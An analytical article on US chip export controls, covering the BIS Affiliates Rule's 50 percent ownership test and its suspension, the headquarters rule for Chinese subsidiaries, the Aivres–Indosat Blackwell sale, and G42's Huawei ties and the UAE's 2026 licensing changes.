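A data-centre company in Kenya with two listed shareholders, one holding 30 percent and the other 25, would be restricted because together they own 55 percent. Suppose the larger shareholder's entry covers only goods on the US control list, with case-by-case review, while the smaller one's covers every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. The smaller shareholder's stricter terms would apply to the Kenyan company. If that shareholder then sold 6 percent of the company to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49 percent and none of the restrictions would apply.

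One listed shareholder owns 49 percent of a second company, and thousands of small investors own the rest. That shareholder can probably choose the board, but the company is still unrestricted. BIS regards a significant minority stake as a red flag in its own right and expects the exporter to check that the goods will not be passed on to the shareholder. It also warns that companies with such shareholders may be listed later.

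In the third case, a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a regional company, which owns 60 percent of a data centre. The listed company's economic interest in the data centre is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, but the exporter doesn't multiply the stakes to decide whether the data centre is restricted. Each company in the chain is majority-owned by a restricted one, so all of them are restricted. If the listed company instead owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of a data centre, its economic interest is more than twice as large, at 49 percent, but the data centre is unrestricted.

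The fourth company earns 80 percent of its revenue from contracts with a listed company but has no listed shareholder, so the ownership test does not cover it. The customer may have more influence over it than a 50 percent shareholder with no interest in its management would. BIS treats "other significant ties" as a red flag, but its examples are overlapping boards and other signs of control, and a commercial contract is not obviously either. An exporter still has to ask who the company is buying for, because the ordinary Entity List rules apply if the goods are going to the listed customer.

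Because BIS chose a numerical threshold, two exporters who check the same share register will reach the same answer about whether the rule covers a company, which they could not do with a test of influence. But owners can also see exactly how far to reduce their stakes to avoid the rule.

### The Treasury's test and the European one

BIS borrowed the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions. OFAC keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Americans must also freeze the property of any entity that listed parties own 50 percent or more, counting indirect and combined holdings. BIS adapted its guidelines from OFAC's 2014 guidance and argued that exporters already do this ownership analysis for sanctions.

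OFAC bars American companies from almost all dealings with a firm it has blocked. Under the Affiliates Rule, an American company could still buy from a restricted firm, lend to it or invest in it, and would need a licence only to supply items subject to the EAR. Bank compliance departments have also had years to build ownership databases around sanctioned Russians and Iranians, while a distributor of network cards may never have needed one.

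The European Union's asset freezes test for control as well as ownership. EU guidance looks at whether the listed person can appoint most of the board, commands a majority of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders, or can exercise a dominant influence in some other way. A company with a listed 49 percent shareholder and the rest of its shares widely held would probably be covered. A company that depends on a listed customer's contracts could be too, if the contracts gave the customer enough say over how it is run. But shareholder agreements and side letters are rarely public, and lawyers can disagree about whether influence is dominant. BIS's approach is more predictable but easier to evade. BIS invited comments on a threshold below 50 percent and kept the power to list a company individually, whatever its owners' shares.

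### Six weeks in force

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and in much advanced manufacturing. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. Under the resulting truce, China suspended its new controls for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period.

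The formal suspension, in a second Federal Register (2025) notice, took effect on 10 November 2025. BIS did not mention rare earths in it. Under the notice, the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. On 9 November 2026, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the delay or for choosing two months. As of early December 2026, the rule is due to return in about five weeks, and an exporter negotiating a sale for the spring has to find out who owns the customer without knowing whether the rule will be in force.

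The way the government suspended the rule slightly weakens the official case for it. BIS had written that, after consulting four other departments, it had determined the old standard "is not sufficient" to protect national security. Six weeks later, the government suspended the new standard in a trade for rare earths. The original judgement may still have been right, since the government may have valued the rare earths more. But because the suspension was part of a trade, exporters cannot infer from it that BIS now considers affiliates harmless.

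### The arguments over the rule

The case for the rule rests on the history of the list. When a listed company can avoid controls by incorporating a new company, officials have to find each new name themselves. Congress had noticed this problem by December 2023, when, according to Asia Times, the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned firms. BIS added that a general rule would save it from endlessly listing companies one by one. In response to concerns about legitimate trade, BIS (2025) said in its press release that exporters can always apply for a licence, though the presumption of denial limits how much this helps.

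The main objection to the Affiliates Rule is the burden of checking ownership, and BIS conceded much of this in the rule itself. Before the rule, an exporter could search for a customer's name in the government's Consolidated Screening List. That list no longer covers every restricted company, and there is no official list of restricted affiliates. BIS said it might publish guidance on particular companies and pointed exporters to commercial vendors of ownership data. It also acknowledged that ownership records are opaque in some jurisdictions, which is where evasion is most likely.

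BIS expected the rule to generate only 245 more licence applications a year and 35 requests for exclusion. Those figures don't measure the burden well, because an exporter has to investigate all its foreign customers to find the few for which it needs a licence, and many exporters will drop a doubtful customer without applying. Strict liability makes that sensible for a small exporter with hundreds of distributors.

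A listed company can also free a subsidiary from the rule by selling part of its stake to a friendly investor, so that it owns less than 50 percent. Red Flag 29 then helps only if the exporter knows that the subsidiary still has a listed owner. BIS received 29 public comments on the rule and said in both suspension notices that it had not yet considered them and would do so in later rulemaking.

On balance, the 50 percent rule improves on the old standard for majority-owned subsidiaries, where the risk is clear and ownership is usually documented. It does little about minority stakes and nothing about commercial ties. Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on the goods. Accelerators are a special case because another rule already covers many of their buyers.

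### The headquarters rule and its missing year

The headquarters rule applies to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries even if no company in the corporate group is on the Entity List. For about a year, however, it was unclear whether the rule still covered the most powerful chips.

The trouble came from where BIS had put the rule in its regulations. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the rule's history. BIS first wrote it as an end-user control covering both the strongest chips (the ".a" paragraphs of the control list) and the next tier down (".b"). In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for ".a" chips into a new worldwide licence requirement and left ".b" chips where they were. When BIS declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule that May, an exporter could conclude that the requirement for ".a"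 chips no longer applied. On that reading, the Thai subsidiary of a Chinese AI company needed a licence to buy weaker chips but not to buy Nvidia's Blackwell systems, then the best on the market.

In late May 2026, an unsigned paper began to circulate in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS issued its guidance that Sunday, 31 May. It said its non-enforcement policy covered only the requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced. Because the headquarters requirement predated that rule, BIS reasoned, it still applied, and exporters "should continue to seek" licences.

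This is a defensible reading. BIS never deleted the requirement, and nobody had argued that a rule meant to tighten controls should free Chinese subsidiaries to buy the best chips. But BIS took a year to say so, which left honest exporters guessing. It seemed to acknowledge this when it let bona fide data centres keep using what they had. Hogan Lovells takes this to suggest that continued use would not break General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in goods after a violation.

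The guidance also leaves the rule stricter than it was in 2023. The original version applied only if the exporter had knowledge that the chips were destined for a company with a Chinese parent. The requirement for ".a" chips has since moved to a different part of the regulations and no longer has that condition, so an exporter can break it unknowingly, as Hogan Lovells points out.

Estimates of how many chips went through the gap are poor. The Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin quoted one unnamed industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but without shipment records that figure can't be checked. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. A Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because a letter from the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence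 requirement on it. These accounts could both be true, because such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and much of Nvidia's output reaches customers through server makers who may not have received one.

### What a listing adds

Once the headquarters rule applies, listing a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary changes little for accelerators, because the subsidiary already needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. The table shows where listing does make a difference for buyers in a country with no destination requirement.

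| Unlisted buyer | Controlled accelerators | Ordinary US-regulated goods |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | Licence, under the headquarters rule | Usually no licence |
| Subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Licence, under the headquarters rule | Usually no licence now; licence if the Affiliates Rule returns and the parent's entry covers the goods |
| Subsidiary of a listed company based outside D:5 countries and Macau | No licence now; licence if the Affiliates Rule returns and the parent's entry covers them | The same |
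| Joint venture, half owned by a listed Chinese company and half by a German one | Depends on which is the ultimate parent | As for a listed Chinese company's subsidiary |

Ordinary goods matter because a data centre also needs general-purpose processors, storage, network cards and replacement parts. The headquarters rule for accelerators does not cover these goods as such, but a listing that covers all items subject to the EAR can stop them too.

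The headquarters rule is weakest for joint ventures. The BIS guidance of May 2026 depends on who a company's "ultimate parent" is, but it gives no ownership percentage for deciding that. If a company has two equal owners, it may be hard to name one as the parent, and the Kenyan company with listed shareholders at 30 and 25 percent might have no parent. The Affiliates Rule would settle both cases because it adds the stakes together.

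A listing can also matter inside China, because a buyer whose Entity List entry carries a presumption of denial would normally lose the case-by-case license review now available for H200-class chips.

### Aivres, Indosat and INF Tech

None of these rules stopped the best-documented sale by a listed company's affiliate. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described how a Shanghai start-up had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* is the most detailed retelling of the investigation.

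Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers and used to be called Inspur Systems. Aivres built the 2,304 chips into 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 in each. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought the racks for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 per chip including the rest of the rack. The servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

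According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found a customer for Indosat's servers, a Shanghai company called INF Tech that develops AI for finance and health, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase once INF Tech had signed. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. The university had representatives in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract.

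INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told the paper that American and Chinese customers go through the same regulation and that "if it clears all the regulations, we support it." Nvidia said that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. Aivres did not respond, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

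News reports differ on where the servers went. PC Gamer says they arrived in China, while Tom's Hardware says they are in Jakarta and INF Tech uses them remotely. Jakarta is much more likely, because both articles report that lawyers considered the deal lawful, and no export lawyer would say that about delivering 32 Blackwell racks to China without a license. If the servers were in China, INF Tech also would not have needed a telecoms company to run them.

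Assuming the servers stayed in Jakarta, the sale can be checked against the rules of the time one step at a time.

1. Nvidia sold to Aivres inside the United States. A domestic sale is not an export, so neither the Entity List nor the headquarters rule applied to it.
2. Aivres exported to Indonesia, which was then outside the country groups that need a licence for accelerators. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required one, but BIS was not enforcing it.
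3. Indosat was not a Chinese company for the purposes of the headquarters rule. Fortune (2026) describes it as the product of a 2022 merger between Indosat Ooredoo, part of the Qatari group Ooredoo, and Hutchison's Asian telecoms business. Hutchison is based in Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China, but Ooredoo kept control.
4. Inspur had none of the four roles that make a listed company a party to a transaction. Its relative was the seller, and the four roles are all on the receiving side.
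5. INF Tech was not on the Entity List and rented computing time. It never took delivery of a server.

The last step is the most open to dispute. The headquarters rule covers chips that are "for" a company based in China, and Indosat already had a contract with a Chinese customer, INF Tech, when it bought these chips. BIS could have argued that they were in effect for INF Tech, but it seems never to have done so. In November 2026 it wrote a new rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies, which would have been largely unnecessary if the old rule had covered them. On the public evidence, then, the sale broke no rule. It would have been unlawful if Aivres or Indosat had known that the computing power would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

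The same sale would need a licence today, because the November rule added Indonesia to the destinations that require one.

### Why the Affiliates Rule did not apply to Aivres

The Affiliates Rule was in force in October 2025, when Indosat's servers were being installed, but it did not apply to Aivres. BIS limited the rule to foreign companies, and a table accompanying it states that it imposes no restrictions on US entities owned by listed companies. The rule therefore does not cover a company incorporated in California, even if a listed parent owns every share.

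Some coverage gives a different explanation, that Inspur's stake was too small. Asia Times puts it at 33 percent of Aivres, below the 50 percent threshold, but that figure seems to come from misreading the corporate chart. SiliconANGLE reported in March 2025 that Inspur Group owned a third of Inspur Electronic, which owned all of Aivres. Inspur Electronic was itself listed that month, so a listed company owned 100 percent of Aivres. A foreign firm in the same position would have been restricted.

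The ownership structure may have changed since then, or even earlier. Inspur Electronic named Aivres as its wholly owned American distributor in its interim report for 2023, but did not mention it in its annual report for that year, published in April 2024. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times says Aivres became a sister company. Other Chinese commentators claim, without citing any announcement, that an unlisted state-owned company, China Greatwall Technology, now controls it. Aivres does not disclose its owners. An exporter dealing with a foreign company whose ownership was this unclear would have to resolve Red Flag 29, but Nvidia did not have to because Aivres is an American company.

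BIS does not apply the 50 percent rule to American subsidiaries, partly for legal reasons. The Export Control Reform Act provides for a list of "foreign persons", and export controls generally apply when something leaves the country. In theory, the rule need not cover an American subsidiary because the subsidiary must already follow the rules on its own exports, and BIS can investigate it, fine it or deny it export privileges far more easily than it could a company in Shenzhen. That works if the exports need licences, but Aivres's shipments to Indonesia did not.

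The Indosat deal was a small part of Aivres's sales. The New York Times reported in September 2026, based on shipping records, contracts and site visits, that Aivres had sent at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, which would be roughly 70,000 chips at Indosat's price. Eastern Mirror's summary of the investigation adds that after Inspur's listing, Aivres kept the same offices and staff under its new name and continued working for its Chinese parent's business.

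The accounts also differ on the most important legal question, whether the hardware entered China. Eastern Mirror reports that the goods were diverted there. Asia Times reports that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which could mean that those customers rented capacity in Southeast Asia. If the hardware entered China without a licence, that was a serious violation. Renting it out from Malaysia or Indonesia was generally lawful until November 2026. Aivres would also have a legal problem if it had bought restricted goods on behalf of Inspur itself, because a listed company might then be the real purchaser or end-user. The published accounts establish a close relationship between the two companies but do not identify such a shipment.

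Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo replied that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to keep sales within US rules. Officials told the Times that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres but did not say how far the inquiry had got, and no penalty has become public. Nvidia's business with Ooredoo, Indosat's parent, has since grown. In August 2026 Fortune reported that Ooredoo, Nvidia and Nokia were building an AI computing platform aimed at Southeast Asia. Ooredoo's chief executive traced the project back to Indosat's earlier deal with Nvidia.

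Aivres may not be unusual. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia have Chinese owners. It discussed them alongside Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose ownership is disputed. One of the two changed its name after BIS blacklisted its Chinese parent, according to Haslam's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (2026), and the other is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners".

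BIS could deal with such companies without rewriting the Affiliates Rule. It can tell an exporter by letter that particular shipments need a licence, which Nvidia says BIS has already done once, and it could send Aivres a letter covering every accelerator the company ships abroad. The November rule will also cover many of the same sales at their destination. A general ban on domestic sales to Chinese-owned companies would be a much bigger step, because it would extend export law to purchases within the United States.

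## G42: an Emirati company with a Huawei past

Neither the 50 percent rule nor the headquarters rule has ever covered G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, chairs and controls the company. But G42 had equipped its data centres with Huawei hardware and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that it would pass US technology to its partners. They could act on that fear from November 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to Country Group D:4, which included the UAE. Controlled accelerators bound for the UAE then needed a licence, which officials could refuse or make conditional because of business ties that were lawful in themselves. Officials used this power to separate G42 from Huawei. BIS gave up most of this power in July 2026.

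### G42's Chinese partners

G42 was founded in 2018 and is the parent of several of the UAE's main technology companies. Core42 runs its cloud and AI computing business, and Khazna builds data centres. G42's investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

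The New York Times made G42's Chinese ties a public issue on 27 November 2023. American officials said that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that the Biden administration was pressing the company to drop such partners, according to Fortune's (2023) summary of the story. The CIA had also written a classified report on Xiao. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had talked to Sheikh Tahnoon about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to The Decoder. Officials feared that advanced American technology would reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. OpenAI had agreed to let G42 deploy its technology in the Middle East six weeks before the Times story, The Wire China noted.

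Asked about the story two days later at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Xiao said he had seen it but had not "finished reading" it because something more important had come up. He also said that safeguards protected the company's data, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* (2023).

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He wrote little about Huawei beyond saying that the relationship was active. He gave more detail on BGI, a Chinese genetics group. BIS had listed some BGI subsidiaries in March 2023, saying their data could contribute to government surveillance.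 Gallagher argued that G42's computing power would help BGI exploit data it had collected from Americans. His case against Xiao rested on committee documents about a network of companies in the UAE and China, many named after DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance firm that broke up after a scandal in 2019. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter.

BIS did not put G42 on the list. But G42 has confirmed the basic facts about Huawei and the Chinese shareholdings, so they do not depend on intelligence sources. The most detailed confirmation is in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which four researchers wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, after visiting the UAE in October 2024. The UAE government paid for some of the delegation's travel but not for the research. A senior G42 representative told the researchers that the company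 had held passive investments in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor, both of which Huawei had once owned. Another said that G42 had thrown out Chinese hardware, some of it Huawei's, that had cost between $1.7 billion and $2 billion.

Owning the shares was legal, and so was buying that hardware, as it is for any Huawei customer not on the list. The ties were evidence of whom G42 trusted and who knew its systems, but not evidence that G42 had passed anything on.

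### Missile software, but no diverted chips on record

The Financial Times reported the most serious allegation of an actual transfer on 25 October 2025. It said American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei and helped China extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two of the Financial Times's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese fighters an advantage over American ones in a war over Taiwan.

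G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the sources' motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The sources were anonymous, and the government has not published the intelligence. Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a critic of chip exports to the Gulf, described G42's involvement as unconfirmed in its *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), though it recommended that the administration consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

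American officials who accepted the intelligence still disagreed about what G42 had known. Software that finds an efficient flight path has civilian uses, and G42 has businesses in aeronautics and satellites. It could have supplied such software to Huawei without knowing that the Chinese military would get it. The transfer may also have been legal. The EAR would have covered the software if it was American or contained enough controlled American content, but the published accounts do not identify its origin. *American National Security for Sale*, a later report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, cites the Financial Times for the claim that G42 gave China "U.S. technology", but neither Middle East Eye nor The Week describes the technology as American in retelling the story.

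If the report is right, know-how reached a blacklisted company through a partner that was not blacklisted, without any transfer of chips. Removing Huawei's servers from G42's data centres would not have prevented this. The alleged transfer also came before G42 promised to cut ties with its Chinese partners, so it reflects badly on G42's earlier conduct but does not show that G42 broke the promise.

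There is no comparable allegation about controlled accelerators. Gallagher warned of the risk that American hardware would go to G42's Chinese affiliates, and of the consequences if Huawei could obtain computing power through partners like G42. Neither he nor the Senate Democrats who compiled the public case against G42 two years later described a shipment.

That record offers limited reassurance, because G42 has had few controlled chips to divert. It was only beginning to deploy Nvidia's H100s in September 2024, and by July 2026 it had received only a first batch of the newer Blackwell chips. Remote use of those chips by a Chinese customer would also not require moving any servers.

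### The price of American chips

G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware suppliers in December 2023. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2023). American officials had made clear that the company had to choose. According to The Week, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told senior Emiratis that the rule was "one strike and you're out".

G42 seems to have kept its promise about hardware. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) cites people familiar with the work who said that even parts nobody had plugged in were removed. Microsoft had a commercial interest in saying the equipment was gone, but it also had a lot to lose if any was found later. A G42 representative admitted that a sizable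 part of the hardware had already lost much of its value, so the $2 billion figure overstates what the company gave up.

The sale of the Chinese shares is less convincing. G42 told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, and in February 2024 its investment arm, 42X Fund, said it had exited all its Chinese investments. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken them over. Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees Lunate. CSIS judged this more a reorganisation than a true divestment, which is fair. For chips, the shares mattered less than the hardware, because a small stake in ByteDance gives its owner some interest in ByteDance's success but gives ByteDance no access to the owner's data centres. The transfer to Lunate matters mainly because G42 presented it as a break, even though Sheikh Tahnoon remained in charge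 of the investments.

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's Azure cloud. FDD says the Biden administration held up the deal until G42 made concessions, including removing Huawei's equipment. Two months after the announcement, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because Microsoft had offered an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024).

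The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the companies, written in consultation with both governments. According to Microsoft (2025), it covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers. According to reporting cited by CSIS, the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or with armed forces. Microsoft, which owns part of G42, is best placed to notice if G42 breaks these terms and to enforce them.

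### What the licences required

The government had its own conditions. In late 2024 Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials had approved a licence for advanced chips to go to a data centre that Microsoft operated in the UAE. People who knew the terms said that Microsoft had to keep several groups out of the facility:

- personnel from Country Group D:5 countries;
- personnel on the Entity List;
- anyone physically in China, anyone from the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation with its head office in China;
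- people under Treasury sanctions.

The licence also prohibited training AI models there for people from D:5 countries.

These terms went well beyond the general law at the time. The Entity List would not have stopped an unlisted Chinese start-up from renting the chips, and no general rule covered ordinary commercial model training for Chinese customers. Officials could impose these limits on the UAE two years before BIS wrote a general rule on data centres because exporting the chips there required a licence. Chips sent to Indonesia did not need one then, so officials could not have imposed the same limits there.

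Semafor reported in September 2024 that the government had also approved Nvidia chips for G42 itself, including a sizable order of H100s. CSIS describes the approved chips as going to a Microsoft-operated facility, so the two accounts may partly describe the same chips. Either way, the quantities were modest. Microsoft says its licences under President Biden allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. If Microsoft converted by TPP, that is a little under 7,000 H100s.

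G42 added its own protections. It told Semafor that it screens customers, workers and visitors and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres. It monitors computing loads for signs that a customer is training a very large model, and it has hired contractors that work for the US Defense Department to test its defences. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft and found its controls consistent with normal commercial practice, although they could not fully verify the company's claims. They doubted that such controls would stop a determined attack by a state, and had the same doubt about data centres in the United States. A G42 executive complained to them that compliance was driving customers to less careful competitors.

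The Trump administration began with a much larger plan, a preliminary agreement with the UAE in May 2025 on up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies' projects in the UAE. But the first approvals left G42 out. Microsoft received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, and in October officials cleared exports worth billions of dollars for other American companies, such as Oracle. By then G42 had few improvements left to offer. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quoted a company spokesperson who said its safeguards gave "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse".

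On 19 November 2025, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best chips at the time. That is enough for each company to fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify, and BIS promised to monitor compliance. The decision worried some former officials, one of whom told Middle East Eye that the UAE was unlikely to prove loyal to the United States.

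### The rule of July 2026

Eight months later BIS removed the need for a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule effective 10 July 2026, moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a favoured group that includes long-standing NATO allies. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the American economy and its export controls.

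Joining A:5 would normally have freed accelerators for the whole country, but BIS made an exception. Chips going to the UAE still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end-user are on a new list of approved recipients. That list contains:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

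BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found and Sheikh Tahnoon heads.

The exclusion of state-owned companies matters because it means that e&, the UAE's state-owned telecoms operator, still needs a licence for accelerators. In February 2024, after G42 had promised to give up Huawei, e& signed an agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that extended to data centres. Khazna probably also needs a licence if it is the ultimate consignee, since BIS extended the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but did not say that G42's approval covers its own.

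Other companies can apply to join the list. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which vote on additions to the Entity List, have no formal role in this decision.

The table compares the checks on G42 and Core42 before and after the rule. The 2024 and 2025 licences differed, and the terms of the Microsoft licence are the best known.

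| Check | Under the licences of 2024 and 2025 | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval before shipment | Yes | No |
| Limit on quantity | Yes, 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 in 2025 | None |
| Ban on staff from D:5 countries or listed parties | Yes, at the Microsoft-operated site | Not as a licence condition; G42 says it excludes Chinese nationals |
| Ban on training models for D:5 users | Yes, at the Microsoft-operated site | Only for weapons or military-intelligence purposes, until the rule of November 2026 |
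| Security and reporting duties to BIS | Yes | Not as a licence condition |
| Licence to pass chips to a listed company or a Chinese-owned one | Yes | Yes |
| Licence to pass chips to an unapproved company in the UAE | Yes | Yes |

BIS stated that being on the approved list does not override the controls on end-users and end uses. Covington explains that the headquarters rule therefore still applies in the UAE, as does the May 2025 policy on training models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country.

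The largest loss was control over remote access. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article on the American national security law site Just Security, points out that the limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres were conditions of licences that no longer apply. For four months, G42 could apparently have rented new chips to a Chinese company for commercial work without an American licence, because a remote customer is hard to treat as an end-user. The November 2026 rule has since partly restored the limits.

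The US government also lost information. Under a licence, G42 had to report to BIS, and BIS could withhold the next licence. According to Just Security, the government now has less visibility and less legal authority in the Gulf. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagreed with such criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and saying that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

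### Turning G42 into an American company

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said the two companies will have to apply to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Just Security quotes a report that Emirati officials promised G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

G42 had begun to look for such investors by the summer. In July, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to Americans. In September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars. That left little time to sell most of a company of this size by April.

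BIS did not say in the rule what would make G42 an American company. It could have meant a majority of the shares, a majority of the votes, a head office in the United States or incorporation there. The choice matters because Sheikh Tahnoon could sell most of the shares to passive American funds and still appoint the managers who decide whom G42 serves.

American ownership would probably give the US government more influence over G42, since American courts and investigators could easily reach its new owners. But it would not reveal who uses the chips. Aivres is a Californian company, yet a start-up in Shanghai used its servers in Jakarta. Missing a deadline would not necessarily hurt G42 much, because it could apply for the same status through the 30-day procedure. BIS could then ask for the security and reporting terms that it dropped in July.

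### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Some critics suspect the Trump family's finances influenced these decisions. According to the Senate Democrats, who rely largely on a Wall Street Journal investigation, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons launched with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became the president's Middle East envoy. The buyer paid $500 million, of which at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family companies up front. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

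The Senate Democrats list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the approval of 35,000 chips, and write that they "raise the possibility" of pay-to-play, but they do not show that anyone agreed to exchange chips for money. The order of events is inconclusive, because the Biden administration had approved chips for the UAE before the investment, and the Trump administration excluded G42 from its first approvals nine months after the investment. The July rule also has other explanations, such as the UAE's support in the war with Iran.

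The conflict of interest is a problem even if it explains none of the approvals. A licence condition deters diversion only if the company expects officials to enforce it. If BIS found that G42 had broken the rules, it would have to act against a company whose chairman had made the president's family richer and whose chief executive sat on the board of the family's business.

### What engagement achieved

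Supporters of selling chips to the UAE argue that China could not match the American offer. In early 2025 CSIS described that offer as a complete package of chips, models and cloud services, and reasoned that foreign governments would accept the attached conditions to get it. If Washington refused to sell, Huawei would offer its own. Microsoft executives added that once the UAE's government and companies had built their systems on Azure, switching back to Huawei would be too difficult. They hoped to use G42's money to do the same in other countries, beginning with a data centre in Kenya.

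G42's removal of Huawei hardware is good evidence for the first part of this argument. An American threat to withhold chips led a company with close ties to the Emirati government to remove equipment that it was free to keep. The claim about lock-in is weaker. CSIS noted that large AI companies have the engineers to work across several cloud systems, and that G42 aims to make its software independent of any one chip supplier. G42 has bought from Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, though those two companies are also American and subject to the same export controls.

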